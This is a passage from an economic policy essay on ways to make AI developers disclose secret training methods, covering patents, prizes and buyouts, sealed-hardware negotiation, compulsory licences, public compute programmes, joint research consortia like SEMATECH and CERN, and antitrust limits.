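The seller could instead prove what the method does without showing how it works. But the buyer may not know what to ask the seller to prove. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who wants a forklift, gets proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, and finds that it is an elephant. Rivals also learn from the proof that the result is possible, which may be enough to start them working on it.

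### Patents

Patent law avoids the paradox by letting buyers read about an invention without giving them the right to use it. The inventor publishes a description that would let a skilled person reproduce the invention, and in return can normally stop others from using it until 20 years after filing.

This bargain leads companies to disclose few AI training methods. Apart from the legal doubts about patenting abstract ideas, a patent is worth little to a holder who can't detect infringement. A manufacturer can buy a rival's machine and take it apart to see how it works, but an AI company uses a training method inside its own data centre, and the finished model may show no trace of it. Patenting the method would reveal it to competitors worldwide, and the owner would have to guess which of them had used it. Secrecy is also fairly safe, because under US law a company that has used a method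 commercially for at least a year before someone else files for a patent on it can usually go on using it.

Patents should work better for a drug or battery material that a model discovers, because anyone who copies it has to sell the copy openly. But the protection is still limited. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) cites a study in which competitors imitated 60% of a sample of patented innovations within four years, at about two-thirds of the original cost.

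### Prizes and buyouts

A government or charity can pay the developer to release its work to everyone. In the disclosure test's example, publishing the training method would leave its developer $45 million worse off, so the payment must be at least that much. Everyone else would gain $90 million after allowing for harm, so any price in between would benefit both sides. The payment itself only transfers money, but the taxes that fund it discourage some useful activity. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage, a $45 million payment does $13.5 million of damage, which reduces society's gain from $45 million to $31.5 million.

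Payment also avoids the main drawback of compulsion, which is that it discourages developers from funding research. The method was worth $100 million to its developer as a secret and $55 million if the law forced publication. A $45 million payment for publishing restores the full $100 million, so the developer would still fund a project that costs $60 million. It is hard to establish that $45 million is the right amount, because the developer has an incentive to name a higher one.

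A sponsor can avoid this haggling by announcing a prize beforehand, if it knows what to ask for. The Rockefeller Foundation once offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that was 99% accurate and cost less than 25 cents to make. Kremer points out that a slightly less accurate test that was much cheaper and faster would have won nothing. A sponsor could offer a prize for a published method of resisting jailbreaks, but not for a training technique that no outsider has thought of.

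Kremer proposes setting the price after the invention, using an auction. Companies submit sealed bids for a patent, and the government uses them to estimate the patent's value to a private owner. It offers the inventor that value times a markup, and the inventor can refuse. If the inventor accepts, the government usually puts the patent in the public domain. But it sells a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid.

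The random sales give companies a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. A company that bids more risks having to overpay for the patent. It gains nothing by bidding less, because the winner pays the next-highest bid, so a company's own bid affects only whether it wins.

Kremer suggests a markup of at least two, because research seems to return at least twice as much to society as to the firm paying for it. The markup also helps when the inventor knows more than the bidders about the patent's value. Suppose the bidders know only that a patent is worth between 20 and 100, with every value equally likely. Without a markup, the inventor would sell only if the offer was more than the patent was worth, so cautious bidders would offer 20. With a markup of two, they can bid the average of 60. The government then offers 120, so every inventor sells.

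An inventor could bribe a company to bid high, since the company would probably never have to pay. Kremer would therefore base the government's offer on the third-highest bid, so the inventor would have to bribe three companies.

He warned that the auction would not suit markets with few bidders or fields where patents protect inventions poorly, and both problems apply to AI training methods. Bidders would need to examine the unpatented secret, so the losers would know it too. The government couldn't sell the winner exclusive use, because the original developer would keep using the method. Rival developers would also be tempted to bid too high, because a bigger offer makes the seller more likely to accept, and the rivals would then usually get the method free.

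For an unpatented secret, independent experts would have to replace the bidders. France did something similar in 1839. Louis Daguerre had exhibited his photographs but couldn't find anyone to pay 200,000 francs for the instructions. He explained the process in confidence to the scientist and politician François Arago, who persuaded the government to buy it. Daguerre got a pension of 6,000 francs a year and his partner got 4,000. Within months his manual was available in a dozen languages, and others were improving the lenses and chemistry.

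Experts can more easily judge whether a training method works than how much it will be worth. The government could therefore pay part of the price later, as a share of the computing costs that other developers save. The Soviet Union rewarded inventors of industrial processes this way. But a seller who has already disclosed the secret has little protection if the buyer changes its mind. South Carolina bought the state rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000 in 1802, then stopped paying, sued for the return of its money and had him arrested. The legislature reversed its position in 1804. A developer would be safer if a third party held the money before it published anything.

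### Negotiating inside sealed hardware

If a deal falls through, a secret can be erased from a computer program's memory but not from a human expert's. Stephenson and colleagues rely on this in what they call an NDAI agreement. The buyer and seller each send a software agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. The seller's agent reveals the secret to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain. If they agree, the system sends the secret to the buyer and the money to the seller. Otherwise it deletes its copy of the secret and the agents' conversation.

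Suppose a method is worth 100 to the buyer and 40 to an owner who must exploit it alone. Without protection, the owner reveals nothing and makes 40. Inside the sealed hardware, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the buyer pays 70 and each side is 30 better off. The main theorem is that full disclosure at such a price is the only equilibrium, provided the agents act faithfully and the secret is worth less than the hardware can safely protect. If the secret is worth more, the owner reveals only part of it. The arrangement still works when the agents make moderate mistakes, because the budget limits overpayment and the owner's agent can reject a low offer.

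The security limit depends on whether the people running the hardware would profit from stealing the secret. In one illustration, the system splits the secret among five cloud companies, any three of which could reconstruct it. Stephenson and colleagues assume that three colluding companies would have a 4.4% chance of getting caught and would each lose $7.5 billion if caught. On these figures, theft is unprofitable if the secret is worth less than about $1.03 billion.

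They call the assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the limit is sensitive to them. Halving the chance of detecting a breach at each company would cut the limit to about $0.5 billion. The $7.5 billion penalty also depends on a forecast of how large the market for secure computing will become. A method that made computing 10% cheaper would save $2 billion for a developer that spends $20 billion on it, so some training secrets are probably already too valuable for this design.

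The hardware may also fail. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected systems by attaching equipment that cost less than $1,000 to a machine's memory. A buyer should therefore not host the negotiation in its own data centre. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk and recommend extra protection against physical access.

The agents must also be willing to disclose information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models act as sellers of ten inventions and varied the information each model received about its surroundings. Another model scored how much of the invention the seller's reply revealed.

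| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| It was not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It was in secure hardware, with no way to check | 0.445 |
| It was in secure hardware, and a check passed | 0.468 |
| It was supposedly in secure hardware, but a check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models became more guarded when a check failed. When a check passed, seven became more open and three disclosed less, two of them by about 71%. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models could recognise danger but could not reliably verify safety. This looks solvable, because an ordinary program could check the hardware before the owner loads the secret, so the agent would not have to judge its safety. The experiment used simulated checks outside secure hardware, and newer models may behave differently.

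More fundamentally, the economic model leaves out competition between buyer and seller. It fits a university group selling to a frontier developer, but not a frontier developer selling to a rival that might use the method to take the seller's customers. A sale also discloses the secret only to the buyer. For everyone to benefit, the buyer would have to be a government or charity that intended to publish.

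### Conditions on public money

Governments can also attach disclosure conditions to money they already spend. The funders of the Human Genome Project required laboratories to release data daily, and this worked because the laboratories needed the grants. Such conditions are weaker if nobody enforces them. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities and companies keep patents on federally funded inventions, but it allows the government to make them license those inventions to others in some circumstances. No federal agency used that power in the law's first 40 years.

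Frontier developers depend less on public money. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company would probably turn down a contract of that size if it had to publish a training method worth billions. But it might well agree to give the department its test findings, or to publish a safety method developed with the money.

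### Compulsory licences and the Bell decree

A government can also force a company to share its inventions at a set price, which may be zero. The best evidence comes from the Bell System, which dominated American telephone service. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone. More than half of those patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

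*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared these patents with similar ones from other companies and found that the settlement raised other inventors' citations to Bell's patents by 17% between 1955 and 1960. The increase was 32% among young, small companies and individual inventors, and about 6% among the rest. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) describe the rise in innovation as lasting but confined to markets outside telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories, so a competitor with a free licence had hardly anyone to sell to. A free licence for a training method would likewise do little for a company without chips or customers.

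Bell's patents were already public, whereas AI developers withhold the knowledge itself, so the transistor is a more relevant case. In 1952, while the antitrust case was still running, Bell held a nine-day symposium on the technology and showed visitors its factory. Thirty companies then took licences, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties. Citations to transistor-related patents rose by about 52% from 1953, and abolishing royalties in 1956 seems to have added little. Watzinger and colleagues caution against relying on the size of this effect, because the transistor was exceptional. The episode still suggests that access and teaching mattered more than removing royalties.

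Courts have ordered companies to share technical knowledge as well as grant licences. The Department of Justice obtained a judgment that made H. K. Porter, a manufacturer of electrical resistance products, provide know-how to actual or potential competitors. In another case, the department secured technical help for manufacturers at specified maximum charges. A judge can also settle a disputed price. The ruling in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981) mentions a company that asked the court to set interim rates for a Bell licence, followed by reasonable royalties.

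Bell's research did not shrink noticeably after the settlement, but this is weak evidence that an AI company would also keep up its research, because regulators let Bell earn a return on its investments and it could still charge for later patents. Compulsory licences of this kind also usually follow an antitrust case. If Congress ordered developers to publish their secrets without such a case, it might still have to pay them, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property.

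### Who pays, and for what?

Taxpayers in one country may be reluctant to buy a secret for the whole world. *The Political Economy of Patent Buyouts* examines this conflict, in which some countries benefit from the published knowledge without paying an equal share. The conflict would be especially strong in AI, because an American government that published a training method would also give it to Chinese developers. A levy on large developers would shift more of the cost to those who benefit. North Carolina and Tennessee paid Whitney this way, by taxing cotton gins and giving him the proceeds.

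Cost is another obstacle. Kremer suggested that a private foundation could run a first trial and that, if it went well, the government could consider a budget of perhaps $100 million. That would buy two methods at $45 million each, but a single secret worth $2 billion would cost 20 times the budget. Public money would buy more disclosure if it were spent on safety methods, failed experiments and scientific discoveries, because the developer often loses little by sharing these beyond the time spent writing them up.

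Payment could also lead companies to hold back work they would otherwise have published. Suppose developers would release six of ten methods for nothing and the other four for $45 million each. If the government can't tell which is which, it pays $450 million for all ten to get four extra methods, or $112.5 million each. That is more than the $90 million that others gain from one. Companies respond to such incentives. By early 1955 Bell expected to have to license its existing patents free, and it began delaying new ones at the patent office so that they would be issued after the cut-off date.

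Developers might also divide one discovery into several and sell each separately. Kremer gives the case of two inventions worth little separately but a great deal together. If each is worth 10 alone and the pair is worth 100, the second adds 90 once the first is public. A government that bought them separately could pay 90 for each, or 180 before any markup, for a pair worth 100. The many parts of a training recipe depend on each other, so a sponsor should buy the recipe only as a whole.

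Competition between developers partly protects against deliberate delay. If a sponsor pays only the first company to submit a method, a company that waits for a higher price risks losing the payment to a rival that finds the same method. That risk is real for methods that others rediscover within months, but paying for those methods brings publication forward the least.

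## Pooled compute and joint research

Outsiders can discover a withheld method themselves and publish it, instead of buying it from the developer. To do this they need computing power, which a government can supply without any developer's consent. Pooled compute is computing power that several organisations or a government fund and share for research. It could also support a more ambitious arrangement, in which developers pay for research together and share the results, though this would require them to give up some of their secrecy.

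### Public compute in late 2026

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free use of computers, data and models. It began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot, and the government is now making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. That money pays for coordination and support. The computers belong to federal agencies, universities and companies, and NSF counts more than 25 private partners. One of them, OpenAI, is unlikely to donate computing that would let outsiders rediscover what it keeps secret.

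Britain's AI Research Resource has its own machines. The largest, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million and served about 1,000 projects in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. In every round, more researchers applied than it could serve. Isambard-AI has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A newer machine at Cambridge, Zenith, entered early service in August.

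CalCompute, the public cloud that California's SB 53 proposed, has no computers yet. The state left it out of the budget in May, so an independent group organised the planning consortium with the state agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. In November the agency recommended funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations. The agency wants outside researchers to test advanced models on CalCompute, which would then support inspection as well as research.

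The European Union has the largest plans. In July its supercomputing body invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Industry-led consortia will build and run them, and governments will buy computing time. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks they look more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional public resource, since the consortia must put up 66% of the capital and pay all the running costs. The winning bids were due to be selected in early 2027, and the sites were due to open within 18 months of that. The organisers have since moved one of the two bidding deadlines to February to give governments more time to commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

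| Programme | Money and size | Users so far | Publication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | $35 million for the operations centre; partners supply the computers | About 900 research teams and educators | Results must be open and publishable |
| California's CalCompute | No budget and no machines | None | None yet |
| UK AI Research Resource | Up to £2 billion for all public compute until 2030; about 5,448 Nvidia chips at Bristol | More than 4,000 at Bristol | "Every reasonable effort" to spread useful results |
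| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money and an expected €20 billion of private money | None | None in the announcement |

### The gap between public and private computing

Epoch AI's central estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each chip in Isambard-AI contains an H100-generation processor, so OpenAI had roughly 320 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI (230 to 400 times across Epoch AI's range). The British government plans to expand its computing resource twentyfold by 2030, but OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years.

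Seven gigafactories could together approach the computing power of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, though about three years later and divided among many users. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factories. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000, so seven sites would have at least 500,000, and new chips are more than twice as powerful as an H100. The programme's €30 billion is also small relative to the cost of data centres. A single one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

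Matching one training run takes less compute than matching a whole fleet. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates from Epoch AI's data that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run cost $300 million and an hour on one chip cost $2, the run would take 150 million chip-hours. Isambard-AI would need more than three years to finish it, even with no other users.

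Developers also spend far more on experiments to find out what to train than on the final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final runs for the models it released. An outsider who knew the method could skip most of the experiments. Computing power is therefore a poor substitute for disclosure, because a laboratory with the chips but not the method may have to pay for much or all of the other $4.5 billion of experiments.

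### What outsiders can redo

Public compute is big enough for smaller experiments. In Britain, UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 1.4 million chip-hours per project. Meta reported using about 1.3 million to train the smallest of its Llama 3 models in 2024 and 31 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The largest British award could therefore train the smaller model, and the whole Isambard-AI supercomputer could train the larger one in about eight months. A university could use such an award to test how a safety method or a change in training data affects a small model, but not to check whether the result holds for frontier models.

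Mathematics needs even less compute. Leech and colleagues' rough cost per result implied that OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on the 4,000 problems behind its October release. At $2 an hour, the largest British award is worth $2.8 million, which falls within that range. Mathematicians who wanted to run a similar search in the open could get enough chips but would lack a model as good as OpenAI's. They could use the best downloadable models and publish every failed attempt as well as the proofs. Harvard CMSA's summit called for shared resources to support large collaborations, and such a search would be a good use for them.

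Redoing withheld research means paying for the same discovery twice, but if the second laboratory publishes its results, every later one can avoid the expense. Publishing a rediscovery also does whatever harm publishing the original would have done, so a public programme needs to screen projects in areas such as biology before allocating chips to them.

Users are also expected to publish their results. NAIRR's projects should be open "to the extent possible", according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, and their leaders must file a three-page final report. Britain's position is less clear. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* require the university to make every reasonable effort to ensure that users share their useful results, and forbid commercial use. But companies can now apply for industrial research, and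 start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can get up to a million chip-hours each, so the ban seems out of date. Applicants to the 2026 call also had to review up to five of one another's proposals, which gave companies a good reason to leave valuable secrets out of theirs.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a larger effort, a research commons with enough chips, staff and access to models to work near the frontier. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but thinks having fewer resources might lead its researchers to designs and safety techniques that those laboratories overlook. That is possible, though he gives no example from AI. His argument about dependence on developers is stronger. Anthropic had a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when someone seemed to be using them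 to train a competing system. It reversed the policy after criticism. A developer can withdraw access from researchers who rely on its model, and running downloadable models on public chips protects them from that.

### When joint research exceeds separate research

Developers could avoid paying twice for the same research by doing it together. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published the standard economic model of this in 1988. In the model, two firms first choose how much research to do, then compete to sell the same product. Research that lowers a firm's own cost per unit by x also lowers its rival's by βx, where β is the spillover, a number from 0 to 1.

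A firm's research helps its rival through spillovers that lower the rival's costs, but it also hurts the rival by lowering the firm's own costs and making the firm a tougher competitor. In the model, each unit of research changes the rival's sales in proportion to 2β − 1, where β is the spillover. When β is below one half, research hurts the rival, so two firms that set their research budgets together to maximise joint profit will do less research than they would separately. When β is above one half, research helps the rival, and they will do more.

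Let m be the demand margin, the gap between the most any customer would pay and the firms' initial cost per unit. Let b be the fall in price for each extra unit sold, and let research cost γx²/2. Research per firm is then:

Separate budgets: x = m(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Joint budget: x = m(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The table uses m = 10, b = 1 and γ = 4. The third column adds a firm's own research to what it gets from its rival.

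| Spillover and budget | Research per firm | Total cut in cost per unit | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, separate | 1.14 | 1.36 | 11.8 |
| 0.2, joint | 0.72 | 0.87 | 12.1 |
| 0.8, separate | 0.76 | 1.36 | 13.2 |
| 0.8, joint | 1.22 | 2.20 | 13.6 |
| 1, separate | 0.63 | 1.25 | 13.3 |
| 1, joint | 1.43 | 2.86 | 14.3 |

At a spillover of 0.2, firms that set a joint research budget cut their research by more than a third and earn higher profits. Customers are worse off because the firms try less hard to beat each other.

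The last two rows show the outcome when the firms share everything. Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang found the same pattern in 1992 with a slightly different model. If firms share all their results but set their own budgets, each waits for the other to do the work, and costs fall by less than they would with no agreement. If they also set the budget together, costs fall the most, and both customers and firms do better than under any other arrangement in the study.

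In the example, if AI companies agreed to share their findings without also agreeing on how much research to do, their profits would rise from 11.8 to 13.3 and their progress would slow slightly. This weakens the case for simply pooling findings, although some supporters of a slower race might welcome the slowdown.

The model probably overstates the benefits of joint research. Under its cost formula, two laboratories that each cut costs by 1.43 together spend half as much on research as one that cuts them by 2.86, which is reasonable only if the two never discover the same thing. The model also leaves out harm, so the last row of the table could be the worst if faster progress brings more danger.

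Nobody has measured β for frontier AI. The short delay before rivals catch up suggests that it is fairly high for ordinary training methods. It is probably lower for details that a company can hide inside its own data centre, and growing secrecy should be lowering it further. A joint budget without real sharing would then be the worst arrangement for customers.

### What SEMATECH did

The best-known test of joint research among competitors began in 1987, when 14 American chip makers formed a consortium called SEMATECH. They were losing market share to Japanese firms and wanted to improve their manufacturing. The US government paid $100 million a year, about half the cost.

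In a 1996 study, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chip makers and estimated that the consortium led its members to cut their total research spending by about 9%, or some $300 million. They took this as evidence that members were sharing more and duplicating less. But the drop in spending isn't enough to show this, because a group that had quietly agreed to compete less would also have spent less. American chip makers regained much of their market share in the years after SEMATECH was founded, but a trade agreement with Japan and the growth of the microprocessor business also helped them.

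The SEMATECH members' choice of what to share is more informative for AI. They first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but many were reluctant to reveal the processes that gave them an edge, and SEMATECH moved towards helping the companies that supplied the members' equipment. A better etching machine helped all the members about equally, and none had to reveal its own processes.

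SEMATECH's members kept funding it after federal money ended in 1996, so they evidently thought it was worth the fees. Irwin and Klenow pointed out that if the members would have paid for the work anyway, the subsidy produced no additional research.

Frontier developers could jointly develop tests, monitoring tools or secure hardware, which they all need and which rarely affect a customer's choice of model. They would probably be much less willing to share data recipes and training methods, which matter most to their lead.

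### What CERN's rules show

Supporters of joint AI research often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European governments founded in 1954. Its founding treaty bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993, CERN put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain.

People use "CERN for AI" for very different plans. In 2023 the German non-profit LAION called for an international facility with about 100,000 chips to train open models. The same year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. The European Commission has also compared its gigafactories to CERN, although they will mainly sell computing time to users who work separately. LAION's plan is the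 closest to CERN's practice of publishing its research. The consortium would share the benefits of its models but keep the research secret.

CERN shows that governments can jointly pay for expensive machines for 70 years and still publish what they learn from them. But it has never had to enforce openness against the interests that make AI companies secretive. No member had a better accelerator of its own, and a member that publishes a measurement loses no customers and gives little help to criminals.

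Even CERN's main experiments delay sharing their data. Under a policy they adopted in 2020, they begin releasing it about five years after collecting it, so that the physicists who built the detectors can analyse it first. Almost any AI method would be obsolete before a five-year delay ended.

CERN is also much cheaper, with a budget of roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of CERN's annual budget about every two weeks.

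### Second-rate contributions and closed clubs

A member of a research pool can do best by using the other members' good work and sharing only its own least valuable work. In the earlier example with full sharing and a joint budget, each firm earns 14.3. If one firm secretly does about half its share of the research, its profit rises to 15.4. If it instead does its full share of the research but keeps the results to itself, its profit rises to 18.6 and its honest partner's falls to 7.0, well below the 11.8 the partner could have earned with no agreement and a spillover of 0.2.

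Withholding results is a more dangerous form of cheating than withholding chips or staff, and it is harder to detect. Auditors can count chips and staff, but they can't easily tell whether a member has a better method it hasn't disclosed. A central laboratory with its own employees would help because members could not hide what those employees discovered, though members could still decide which people and ideas to send.

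The members of a pool may also keep their results from everyone else. T. J. Rodgers, whose company Cypress Semiconductor stayed out of SEMATECH, complained that members got early access to equipment that taxpayers had helped to develop. In AI, a pool of the four or five largest developers could spread methods among the companies that already have the most chips and leave universities and start-ups further behind. Most of the public would get nothing from this sharing except perhaps better or cheaper products.

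If a pool publishes its results, outsiders can read them for free, so companies have little reason to pay to join. Such a pool needs either public money or research that its members want badly enough to fund anyway. Giving members the results a few months before publication might be enough of an advantage to attract fees.

### One more racer and one more target

A joint laboratory at the frontier would add a competitor unless its members gave up some of their own work, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams raises the risk of disaster. LAION's plan would have this drawback if it reached the frontier. The Multinational AGI Consortium would avoid it by closing every other frontier project, but governments would have to agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it. A merger of two existing projects would reduce the number of competitors without a treaty, though no leading developer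 has publicly offered to merge.

Pooling also puts more valuable work in one place and lets more people see it. Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation to the atomic bomb project and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Each country had relied partly on the other's vetting. An AI pool with ten member states would have ten sets of security checks, and a spy would need to pass only the weakest.

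A pool can limit this risk by sharing safety tests and monitoring tools widely while keeping model weights on a few guarded machines, where researchers could experiment on them without copying them. The pool would still depend on politics. CERN, for example, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Physicists lost colleagues and equipment, but a member leaving an AI pool would take knowledge of its methods with it.

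### Antitrust limits

Competition law allows much joint research. Under a 1984 US law, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Members who notify the authorities are liable only for the actual damage they cause, instead of three times that amount. SEMATECH's founders relied on this law.

Its protection has two gaps that matter for AI. It generally does not cover an agreement that makes members share inventions they developed outside the venture, or one that restricts their other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. A joint laboratory for safety methods should qualify. A promise to hand over existing training secrets, or to slow down work on new models, probably would not. Such promises are not necessarily illegal, but the members would have less protection if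 sued.

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American car makers of using a joint research agreement to delay devices that reduce pollution. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop. Their behavior was much like that of the two firms with a low spillover and a joint budget, which both earn more by doing less research.

AI companies now face a similar accusation. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because similar public statements are not enough. But the case gives company lawyers a reason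 to object to meetings where competitors discuss research plans, even when the subject is safety.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Antitrust experts seem to agree more with Altman. In *AI & Antitrust*, a survey that the US Chamber of Commerce published in November 2026, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses, many of which buy AI, and the experts who chose to respond may not be typical. Their preference is still sensible. Regulators could use guidance to specify which safety findings competitors may exchange and who should be present, while an exemption might also protect an agreement on prices or on who gets access to a model.

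A pool could reduce its legal risk by notifying the authorities, keeping prices and product plans out of its meetings, and letting new members join for a reasonable fee. Publishing its results would also help, because it is hard to accuse companies of using research to shut out competitors when anyone can read it. These steps would not make a joint slowdown safe from a lawsuit. Governments that want companies to slow down together would do better to require it by law than to let the companies arrange it themselves.
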